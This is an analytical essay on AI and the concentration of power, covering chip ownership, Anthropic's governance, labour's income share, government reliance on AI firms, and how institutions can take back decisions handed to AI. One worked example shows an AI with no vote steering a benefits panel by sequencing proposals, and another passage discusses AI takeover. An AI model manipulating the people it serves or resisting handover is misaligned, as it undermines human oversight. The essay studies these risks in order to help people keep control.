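The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity OpenAI and Anthropic use. Epoch AI also records that Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data centre owned by its rival SpaceX.

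In November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). It could draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 followed with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site at Abilene with 824. These figures show how expensive it has become to compete. They don't measure concentration, because a company with ten medium-sized sites may own more chips than a company with one very large site.

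After Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026, its seven founders together held a little under a tenth of the company but could outvote all the other shareholders combined on most matters. They control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on those matters. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and was worth about $1.75 trillion by the end of the first day. Each founder held more than 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price, each stake was worth about $20 billion.

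A trust whose five members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect and remove most of the board. The founders and employees acting together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Strategic partners hold mostly non-voting shares, and the founders' special share lapses after a transition period if fewer than three of them remain, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic's IPO filing is excellent evidence of who has formal authority over the company, but not of how much influence the company has over others.

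### How much of the fall in labour's share came before AI

American employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, as pay and benefits in the third quarter of 2026. The year is on track to be the first since 1929 in which they get less than half, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026). One would expect this if machines were replacing workers and capital's share of income were rising towards 100%.

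Most of the fall in labour's share of income came before today's AI, however. Labour received 58% of gross domestic income in 1980 and 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by Post Labor Investing (2026). *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that a separate measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. That measure has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). So at least 7 of the 11 points were lost years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

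Part of the fall in labor's share of income is an accounting effect. Changes in tax law encouraged doctors, consultants and other owners who work in their own firms to take their earnings as business profits instead of wages. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to this, in research cited by the economist Jared Bernstein (writing as econjared) in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*

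Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York report in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) that the drop in labour's share since the pandemic was not unusual and followed the pattern of earlier recoveries. They found that it took place within industries, not through a shift from one industry to another. AI could still be a cause, because a firm that automates lowers labour's share within its own industry. The economists also published in June, before the latest figures came out.

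Labour's share of gross domestic income fell by 1.8 points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the average yearly fall since 1980. One year can mislead, and statisticians often revise recent quarters. AI may well have contributed, but perhaps only because companies are spending so much on building it. If wages stay the same while extra profits raise total income by 3.6%, labour's share drops from 51.4% to 49.6% without anyone losing a job. Record profits at chipmakers would have this effect. If AI were replacing workers, labour's share should fall fastest in the industries that use AI most, which a comparison of industries could test.

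Anthropic hopes to earn money from work that people do now. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company in effect put its potential market at $40 trillion, the value of everything knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025. This figure is a pitch to investors, but capturing even a small part of that market would transfer a large amount of income from employees to owners. The transfer would lower labour's share of income, but that measure would not show whether the money went to a few founders or to millions of savers.

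### Who can do without the leading companies

A firm or state that cannot build its own AI can still avoid renting access to someone else's if a good open-weight model exists. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones vary with the test.

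| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability, average since January | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, summer 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4 to 7 months |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI published the first of these estimates and, in *Open-weight models*, the last. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the British institute had put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, so it saw open models catching up. That finding concerned cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The American centre thought the gap was widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling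 behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index showed it holding steady.

Some of the disagreement comes from which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model will handle a benefits office's files.

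A gap of this size matters much more to some users than to others. At the rate of progress METR measured, a model seven months behind handles tasks half as long as the leading model can, and one four months behind handles tasks about two thirds as long. A benefits office could accept that, but a state defending its power grid might not, because an attacker with the best closed model could find flaws that the defender's model misses.

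Open weights would also leave the office dependent in other ways. It would still need chips, and might have to rent them from one of the five companies that own most of them. It would probably also depend on a Chinese model. In September 2025, 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese ones, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Chinese developers could stop publishing, or fall behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that their lag behind American models could grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American laboratories have made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

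Nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded, but Anthropic's customers had no such protection against the export controls of June 2026. The order applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, but the company switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every customer (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 18 days but reserved the right to reconsider (Deccan Herald, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*).

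The AI laboratories also depend on other companies. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, by thezvi's estimate, or about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. If one left, Anthropic would lose income but still owe the same amount for computing. Anthropic and the cloud companies have leverage over each other, because the cloud companies would also suffer if Anthropic could not pay.

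### Whether Washington directs the companies or relies on them

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have technical controls on its models, an internal team and an external auditor to check that they work, and a committee of independent directors to oversee all of this. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five companies that own most of the chips, did not sign.

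The Accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are left to agree on standards at regular meetings, and each hires its own auditor.

The White House said in December that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards must follow by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, in the wording quoted by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

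Earlier events also suggest that the government relies on the companies. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to give agencies early access to their most capable models. A draft had allowed 90 days, but industry figures and some of Trump's advisers objected, and the final order allowed up to 30. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that the companies also gained considerable influence over which models the order covers. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules, then annoyed smaller laboratories by keeping its rulebook private. At the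 December meeting, officials discussed weaknesses in cryptography that AI companies had discovered.

The same government has been willing to coerce AI companies. It needed no new law to impose the June export controls. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers". In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use the company's AI. A federal court ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a page for investors.

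Washington can therefore stop a company almost at once, but it has not shown that it can judge a model's safety without that company's help. The Accord fits this pattern because the government relies on the companies more than it directs them, although they know it could shut off their best products if they refuse. The main test of the Accord will come when an auditor finds a serious fault and the company disagrees. The court ruling suggests that an older institution can still restrain both the executive and its use of the companies.

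### AI and autocratic rule

The best evidence that AI helps existing rulers comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of local governments' purchases with news reports of protests. After unrest in an area, its government bought more facial recognition technology. To test whether the technology worked, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually favours protests led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology.

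The companies also benefited. After winning a government contract, they produced more new software, including products for ordinary customers, and became more likely to export. Rulers and AI companies thus strengthened each other, and the companies showed no sign of displacing the rulers.

The technology was not assigned at random, so places that bought more of it may also have policed protests differently. News reports miss some unrest, especially in a country that censors the news. The study also measured local protests, which seldom threaten the government in Beijing. It covered cameras, so it cannot test Harari's warning about dictators who trust AI to advise them.

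*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later paper by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import facial recognition from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. Institutions in the importing countries tended to weaken at about the same time. This correlation doesn't show that the imports weakened them, since a government that is already dismantling its courts may want facial recognition for the same reason.

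*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu, compares Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance. After introducing it, local governments spent more on security and arrested more activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu's explanation is that rulers have to keep everyone fairly content when they cannot tell who is hostile, but need only arrest their opponents once they can identify them. If this is right, surveillance weakens one of the protections described in the gradual disempowerment thesis, even while the economy still needs people's work.

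### Old owners or new ones

The figures on chips and the research on China favour the prediction that AI entrenches those who already hold power. Anthropic is the best evidence for the opposite prediction, that new owners will displace them. It started in 2021, and within six years its founders controlled one of the most valuable companies in the world. This roughly fits Millidge's argument about new forms of capital.

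But so far the newcomers have joined the incumbents without replacing them. Amazon and Google both supply Anthropic with computing power and own part of it, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, an investor page from Augment. Both therefore gain when Anthropic grows. It may matter little to a claimant or a caseworker whether the few people who own the systems are newly rich or were rich already, since oligarchic power could increase either way.

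Four measurements would help to tell the two predictions apart.

| Measurement | If incumbents are entrenched | If new owners displace them |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips that AI laboratories use | Cloud companies keep nearly all of them | Laboratories buy their own |
| Who profits when customers pay for AI | Mostly chipmakers and cloud companies | Mostly laboratories |
| Who can outvote whom in a laboratory | Older companies gain votes with their stakes | Founders and new investors keep control |
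| Who wins when a government and an AI company disagree | Governments enforce rules that companies oppose | Companies block or rewrite the rules |

Incumbents are clearly ahead in owning computing power, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning it too, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026. Google would still receive the proceeds of that sale. According to Epoch AI, the laboratories' use of computing power has also grown faster than the world's total, which gives them more influence as customers.

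The second is harder to measure, because cloud companies do not report their earnings from each laboratory separately. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so most of the money that passed through it went to its suppliers and staff. On the third, Anthropic's founders have kept control.

The fourth has produced mixed results. The government won in June when it cut off access to Anthropic's models, and the industry won the same month when it shortened the period of early access. The Accord leaves open the possibility that its measures might one day become law. If the Congress that takes office in January 2027 made independent audits compulsory against the companies' wishes, and the companies complied, that would be good evidence that elected institutions still set the rules.

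## Whether decisions handed to AI can be taken back

If elected institutions still set the rules, they could order a benefits office to stop using AI. But the office might be unable to obey if its caseworkers have left and nobody else knows how to judge a file. Kulveit and colleagues argue in their gradual disempowerment thesis that people end up unable to undo their loss of influence, so the thesis depends heavily on whether people can take back decisions they have handed to AI.

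### Measuring who can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to measure how close a group is to being unable to take back decisions it has handed to AI. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, a set of decision-makers whose agreement is enough to determine the outcome. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how many members the minimal ones have, and whether those members are people or AI systems.

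AI can change these figures in three ways. It can replace people, so that fewer of them decide (human disenfranchisement). It can gain decision-making power of its own (AI enfranchisement). It can shape which options reach the people who decide (agenda control). The process ends when a single minimal coalition can settle every choice.

Suppose a panel of five people sets the rules for a benefits office by majority vote, so any three of them can settle a question. The government then replaces two members with copies of one AI system, which always vote alike. The AI now needs only one person's support to win, so the three people can defeat it only if they all agree. If the government replaces a third member with another copy, the AI can decide every question alone.

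The table shows how often a decision-maker's vote would change the result if all the others voted at random.

| Seats held by the AI | Minimal coalitions | AI's vote changes the result | One person's vote changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any three people | – | 37.5% |
| 1 | Any three members | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | The AI and any one person, or all three people | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | The AI alone | 100% | 0% |

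A government that replaced committee members with AI one at a time might see no problem after the first replacement, because the AI would have exactly as much influence as the person it replaced. If the same AI took a second seat, its influence would double. A majority would still take three votes, so someone who counted seats instead of independent decision-makers would miss the change. Two AI systems from different suppliers could have the same effect if they nearly always agreed.

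A single minimal coalition is not always a bad sign. A jury that must be unanimous has only one, made up of all twelve jurors. Anyone using the model to look for a loss of human agency therefore has to check who is in the coalition.

### How an AI without a vote can steer the result

Suppose all five panel members are people again and are choosing who should decide benefit claims. Caseworkers now decide them all. An AI system drafts the proposals but has no vote, and its supplier has set it up to favour automation.

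| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | AI decides all claims | AI decides routine claims | Caseworkers decide all claims |
| Two | AI decides routine claims | Caseworkers decide all claims | AI decides all claims |
| One | Caseworkers decide all claims | AI decides all claims | AI decides routine claims |

In a direct choice between caseworkers and full automation, the panel would keep the caseworkers by three votes to two. The AI therefore first proposes automating only routine claims, which passes by four to one. It then proposes automating the rest, which passes by three to two because the member who opposed the first proposal thinks a mixed system is the worst option. Three of the five members now like the arrangement less than the one they started with.

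They could not have avoided this by thinking ahead. If everyone knows there will be exactly two votes, they know that if they reject the AI's first proposal, the AI can repeat it in the second vote and win. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between automating everything and automating routine claims, and three of the five prefer to automate everything.

Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, prove a general version of this result for legislatures. Someone who has no vote but makes one proposal after another can gain the power of a dictator, even if the voters foresee where the proposals will lead. This happens if, for every outcome except the proposer's favourite, there is another option that both the proposer and a majority prefer. This condition often fails when opinions fall along a line from less automation to more. For example,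 if the fifth member ranked the mixed system second, the panel would stop there.

Even after the second vote, the panel would choose to bring back the caseworkers if anyone proposed it. Its members need the right to put their own questions to a vote far more than extra votes.

An AI can leave options out of the set it shows people. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) distinguishes the authority to carry out an action from the power to select which actions people consider. An agent with selection power can exclude permissible options, rank the others and write the reasons given for each. Suppose the law allows ten outcomes for a disability claim and the system shows a caseworker two. She can veto both, but she is unlikely to choose a third she has never seen.

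### What the coalitions leave out

Identifying the decisive coalitions shows who can settle a question under the present rules, but not whether those people have the skill to judge it. On a panel with three people and two AI seats, the people can outvote the AI in theory, but perhaps not in practice if they have relied on its summaries for ten years.

Looking only at coalitions also leaves out the law around the panel and the power to change its rules. If a court could overturn the panel's decision, or a minister could dismiss the AI, people could still recover control even if the AI held three seats. If the panel chose its own members, however, three people who agreed could vote out an AI with two seats, but nobody could vote out an AI with three.

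RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (Boudreaux, 2026) gives three reasons why people might not be able to take power back from AI systems. The systems would have to agree to give it up, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many organisations would be expensive and complicated. The last two could cause trouble long before AI systems had the power to refuse. For example, a benefits office may already depend too much on its AI to switch it off, even if the AI only makes recommendations.

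Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, such as those on military force or critical infrastructure. If the rule only required three people on the five-member panel, the AI could still win with one ally, and the rule would not affect who drafts the proposals. Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which addresses the omissions more directly. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decisions.

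### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that scenarios in which people gradually lose influence to AI treat them as onlookers. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a loss of influence in one area causes further losses elsewhere. Jedlička objects that it includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also notice what is happening to them, blame someone and organise, and their resistance can slow or redirect a technology.

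Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He thinks workers threatened by AI may be better placed to organise, because many are highly skilled professionals. Resistance could even begin before the technology arrives. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect AI to surpass them, and such a change could prevent the loss of control that was forecast.

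He also doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way, because the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions. This is a good argument against a permanent, worldwide loss, since a country that kept its caseworkers would preserve a working alternative for others to copy.

The machine-breakers are better evidence that people would resist handing decisions to AI than that they could take those decisions back. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI-run security forces could stop a revolt before it began, and the history of the machine-breakers cannot rule that out. Jedlička's critique is therefore a reason to think a smooth decline less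 likely, but it does not show that resistance would succeed.

### What the backlash of 2026 changed

Local votes in the United States on 3 November 2026 strongly support Jedlička's argument. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives. It also cites an estimate, from a group that opposes data centres, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

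Some ballot measures ban data centres, while others apply only to sites that draw more than 25 megawatts or pause new approvals for 180 days. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on the facilities that use the most water, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Earlier restrictions had delayed little construction. Before the vote, the research firm SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 local moratoriums against individual projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that the moratoriums were likely to delay about 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, while SemiAnalysis expected 38 gigawatts to open in 2027. The 2.3-gigawatt estimate left out a statewide pause on permits in Texas. A moratorium usually stops new applications without revoking existing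 approvals, and some expire before a project needs its next permit.

The elections may have little effect on this. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that the United States will add 121 gigawatts of data center capacity between 2027 and 2030. Texas lifted its pause on 17 November, but its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new one. Rystad Energy expects the new pause to delay about 3 gigawatts if it lasts until September 2027. It thinks rules that require developers to pay for grid capacity in advance will have a larger effect, mainly on speculative projects.

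Local opposition has sometimes stopped data centre projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks such campaigns, counted eight projects blocked and nine delayed between March and June 2025, worth $98 billion in total, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Many voters were worried about electricity bills, water and noise. Even a complete ban in their town would not have returned any decisions from AI systems to people, because a company can often build elsewhere and a benefits office can use a data centre in another state.

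Candidates who campaigned against data centres also did well in the midterms. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his opponent "the face of data centers" and won a Senate seat by 50% to 45.1%. According to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Keith Durkin, who directs a public policy institute at Ohio Northern University, warned against attributing such results directly to data centres. The new office-holders may limit how governments and employers use AI, but most had not taken office by early December.

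### A reversal in schools

The best example of a reversal comes from the two largest American school districts. In September 2026 New York City barred pupils up to eighth grade from using generative AI at school for a year. Los Angeles blocked it on school devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026), older students there had previously been able to use AI after lessons in digital literacy, so the district withdrew access it had already given.

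Parents and teachers had campaigned for restrictions in both cities. New York had proposed in March to leave most decisions about student use to individual teachers, but it paused the plan after a backlash. This is close to the corrective feedback that Jedlička describes.

The reversal is only partial. New York's teachers may still use AI for lesson planning and operational tasks, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026), and some high schools will test it with students. Children can still use chatbots at home. AI is also hard to remove from schools because it is now part of search engines and presentation software. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results, but Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that children cannot easily ignore an answer they have already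 seen.

The moratoriums may also be temporary. Both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, but New York's schools chancellor was ready to embrace it by May 2023, and Los Angeles was considering looser rules that August (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). The districts did not face organised opposition in 2023, but Mills Rodrigo expects it if they retreat from their restrictions again.

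Schools could easily go back to teaching without generative AI because they had done so only four years earlier. Their teachers still knew how to set and mark work, and no district had replaced its teachers with chatbots. An office that had automated its claims processing a decade earlier would find it much harder to go back.

### The reply from competition

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control over AI systems. He wants the G20 group of large economies to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks, and independent experts should check their work. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,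 calls for global action* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations".

Although Burnham's speech did not take any decision away from an AI system, it matters because an agreement could answer the strongest objection to relying on resistance, which is that anyone who slows down loses to a rival. President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

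The same pressure affects towns and companies. A town that rejects a data centre loses the tax revenue to the town that accepts it, and a bank that brings back its loan officers has higher costs than its competitors. Public outrage might therefore change who uses AI, or where, without reducing how much people rely on it.

Competition is weaker in many public services. A claimant cannot take a disability claim to a rival benefits office, and schools in Los Angeles will not go bankrupt if schools in Chicago allow chatbots. These institutions can reverse course if voters are willing to pay for it. So the schools' success shows that people can withdraw AI where rivals cannot easily punish them, but it is poor evidence about armies or banks.

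### What taking a decision back requires

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, who may keep real decision rights, ways to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Chin and colleagues likewise count the ability to reset goals as part of control. Someone who chose a system's goal years ago but cannot change it now has lost control, even if the system still pursues that goal perfectly. Whether a benefits office can take decisions back depends on its people, records, legal authority and practice.

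Suppose an office with 100 caseworkers starts using AI to decide all its claims. It dismisses nobody but stops recruiting, and a tenth of the remaining staff leave each year. After seven years it has 48 caseworkers, none of whom has decided a claim in that time. They will probably have lost some skill, and they will be the only people who can train recruits. The office could instead have 20 caseworkers decide a randomly chosen fifth of claims. They would stay in practice, and the office could check the AI's decisions against theirs.

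Staying able to take decisions back costs money, and the case for spending it looks weakest when the AI works well. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a wider version of this problem. When people learn something for their own use, they also add to shared general knowledge, and accurate advice from AI gives them less reason to learn. According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off in this model, while very accurate AI can do more harm than good by eroding shared knowledge, with a possible tipping point. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that an office cannot count on hiring skilled people from elsewhere if every other office has automated too.

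An office that hands decisions to AI needs to keep records that let a person reopen them later. For each decision, it needs the documents in the file, the rule and system version used, and the reasons for the result. If the system also selected the options, the record should include those it left out. Without these records, the office could bring back its caseworkers and still be unable to find the people a faulty update had harmed.

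Somebody must also have the legal authority to stop the system, and the contract must allow it. Votes against data centres have limited effect because state law often protects projects that already have approval, and a ten-year contract could protect an AI supplier similarly. Restrictions imposed quickly may also be less durable. Administrators in Los Angeles imposed their moratorium without a vote of the school board, which surprised its members, and other administrators could presumably lift it just as quietly. The Kansas ban will be harder to lift, but also harder to correct if it proves to be a mistake.

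The office's freedom to take decisions back also depends on its suppliers. *Agentic AI* found that users who lost control of earlier technologies had trouble regaining it where companies owned the infrastructure and set the standards privately. An industry-run foundation governs the technical standards that connect AI agents to other software, and the paper argues that a similar pattern is forming there. An office that can export its files in an open format has a better chance of leaving its supplier.

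Finally, staff have to practise working without AI. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, stresses that military staffs need the expertise to take over from AI if networks fail. Benefits offices may need the same expertise at equally short notice. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham said that the attackers had used AI tools.

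An office could switch off its AI system for a week each year and measure what its staff manage without it. If 1,000 claims arrive each day and staff can decide 400, the backlog grows by 600 a day and would reach 12,000 after twenty working days without the system. The office would then know it needs two and a half times as many caseworkers, or a rule for deciding the most urgent claims first. It should also check the quality of the decisions, because staff who know the AI will return on Monday may rush the easy files and leave the hard ones until then.
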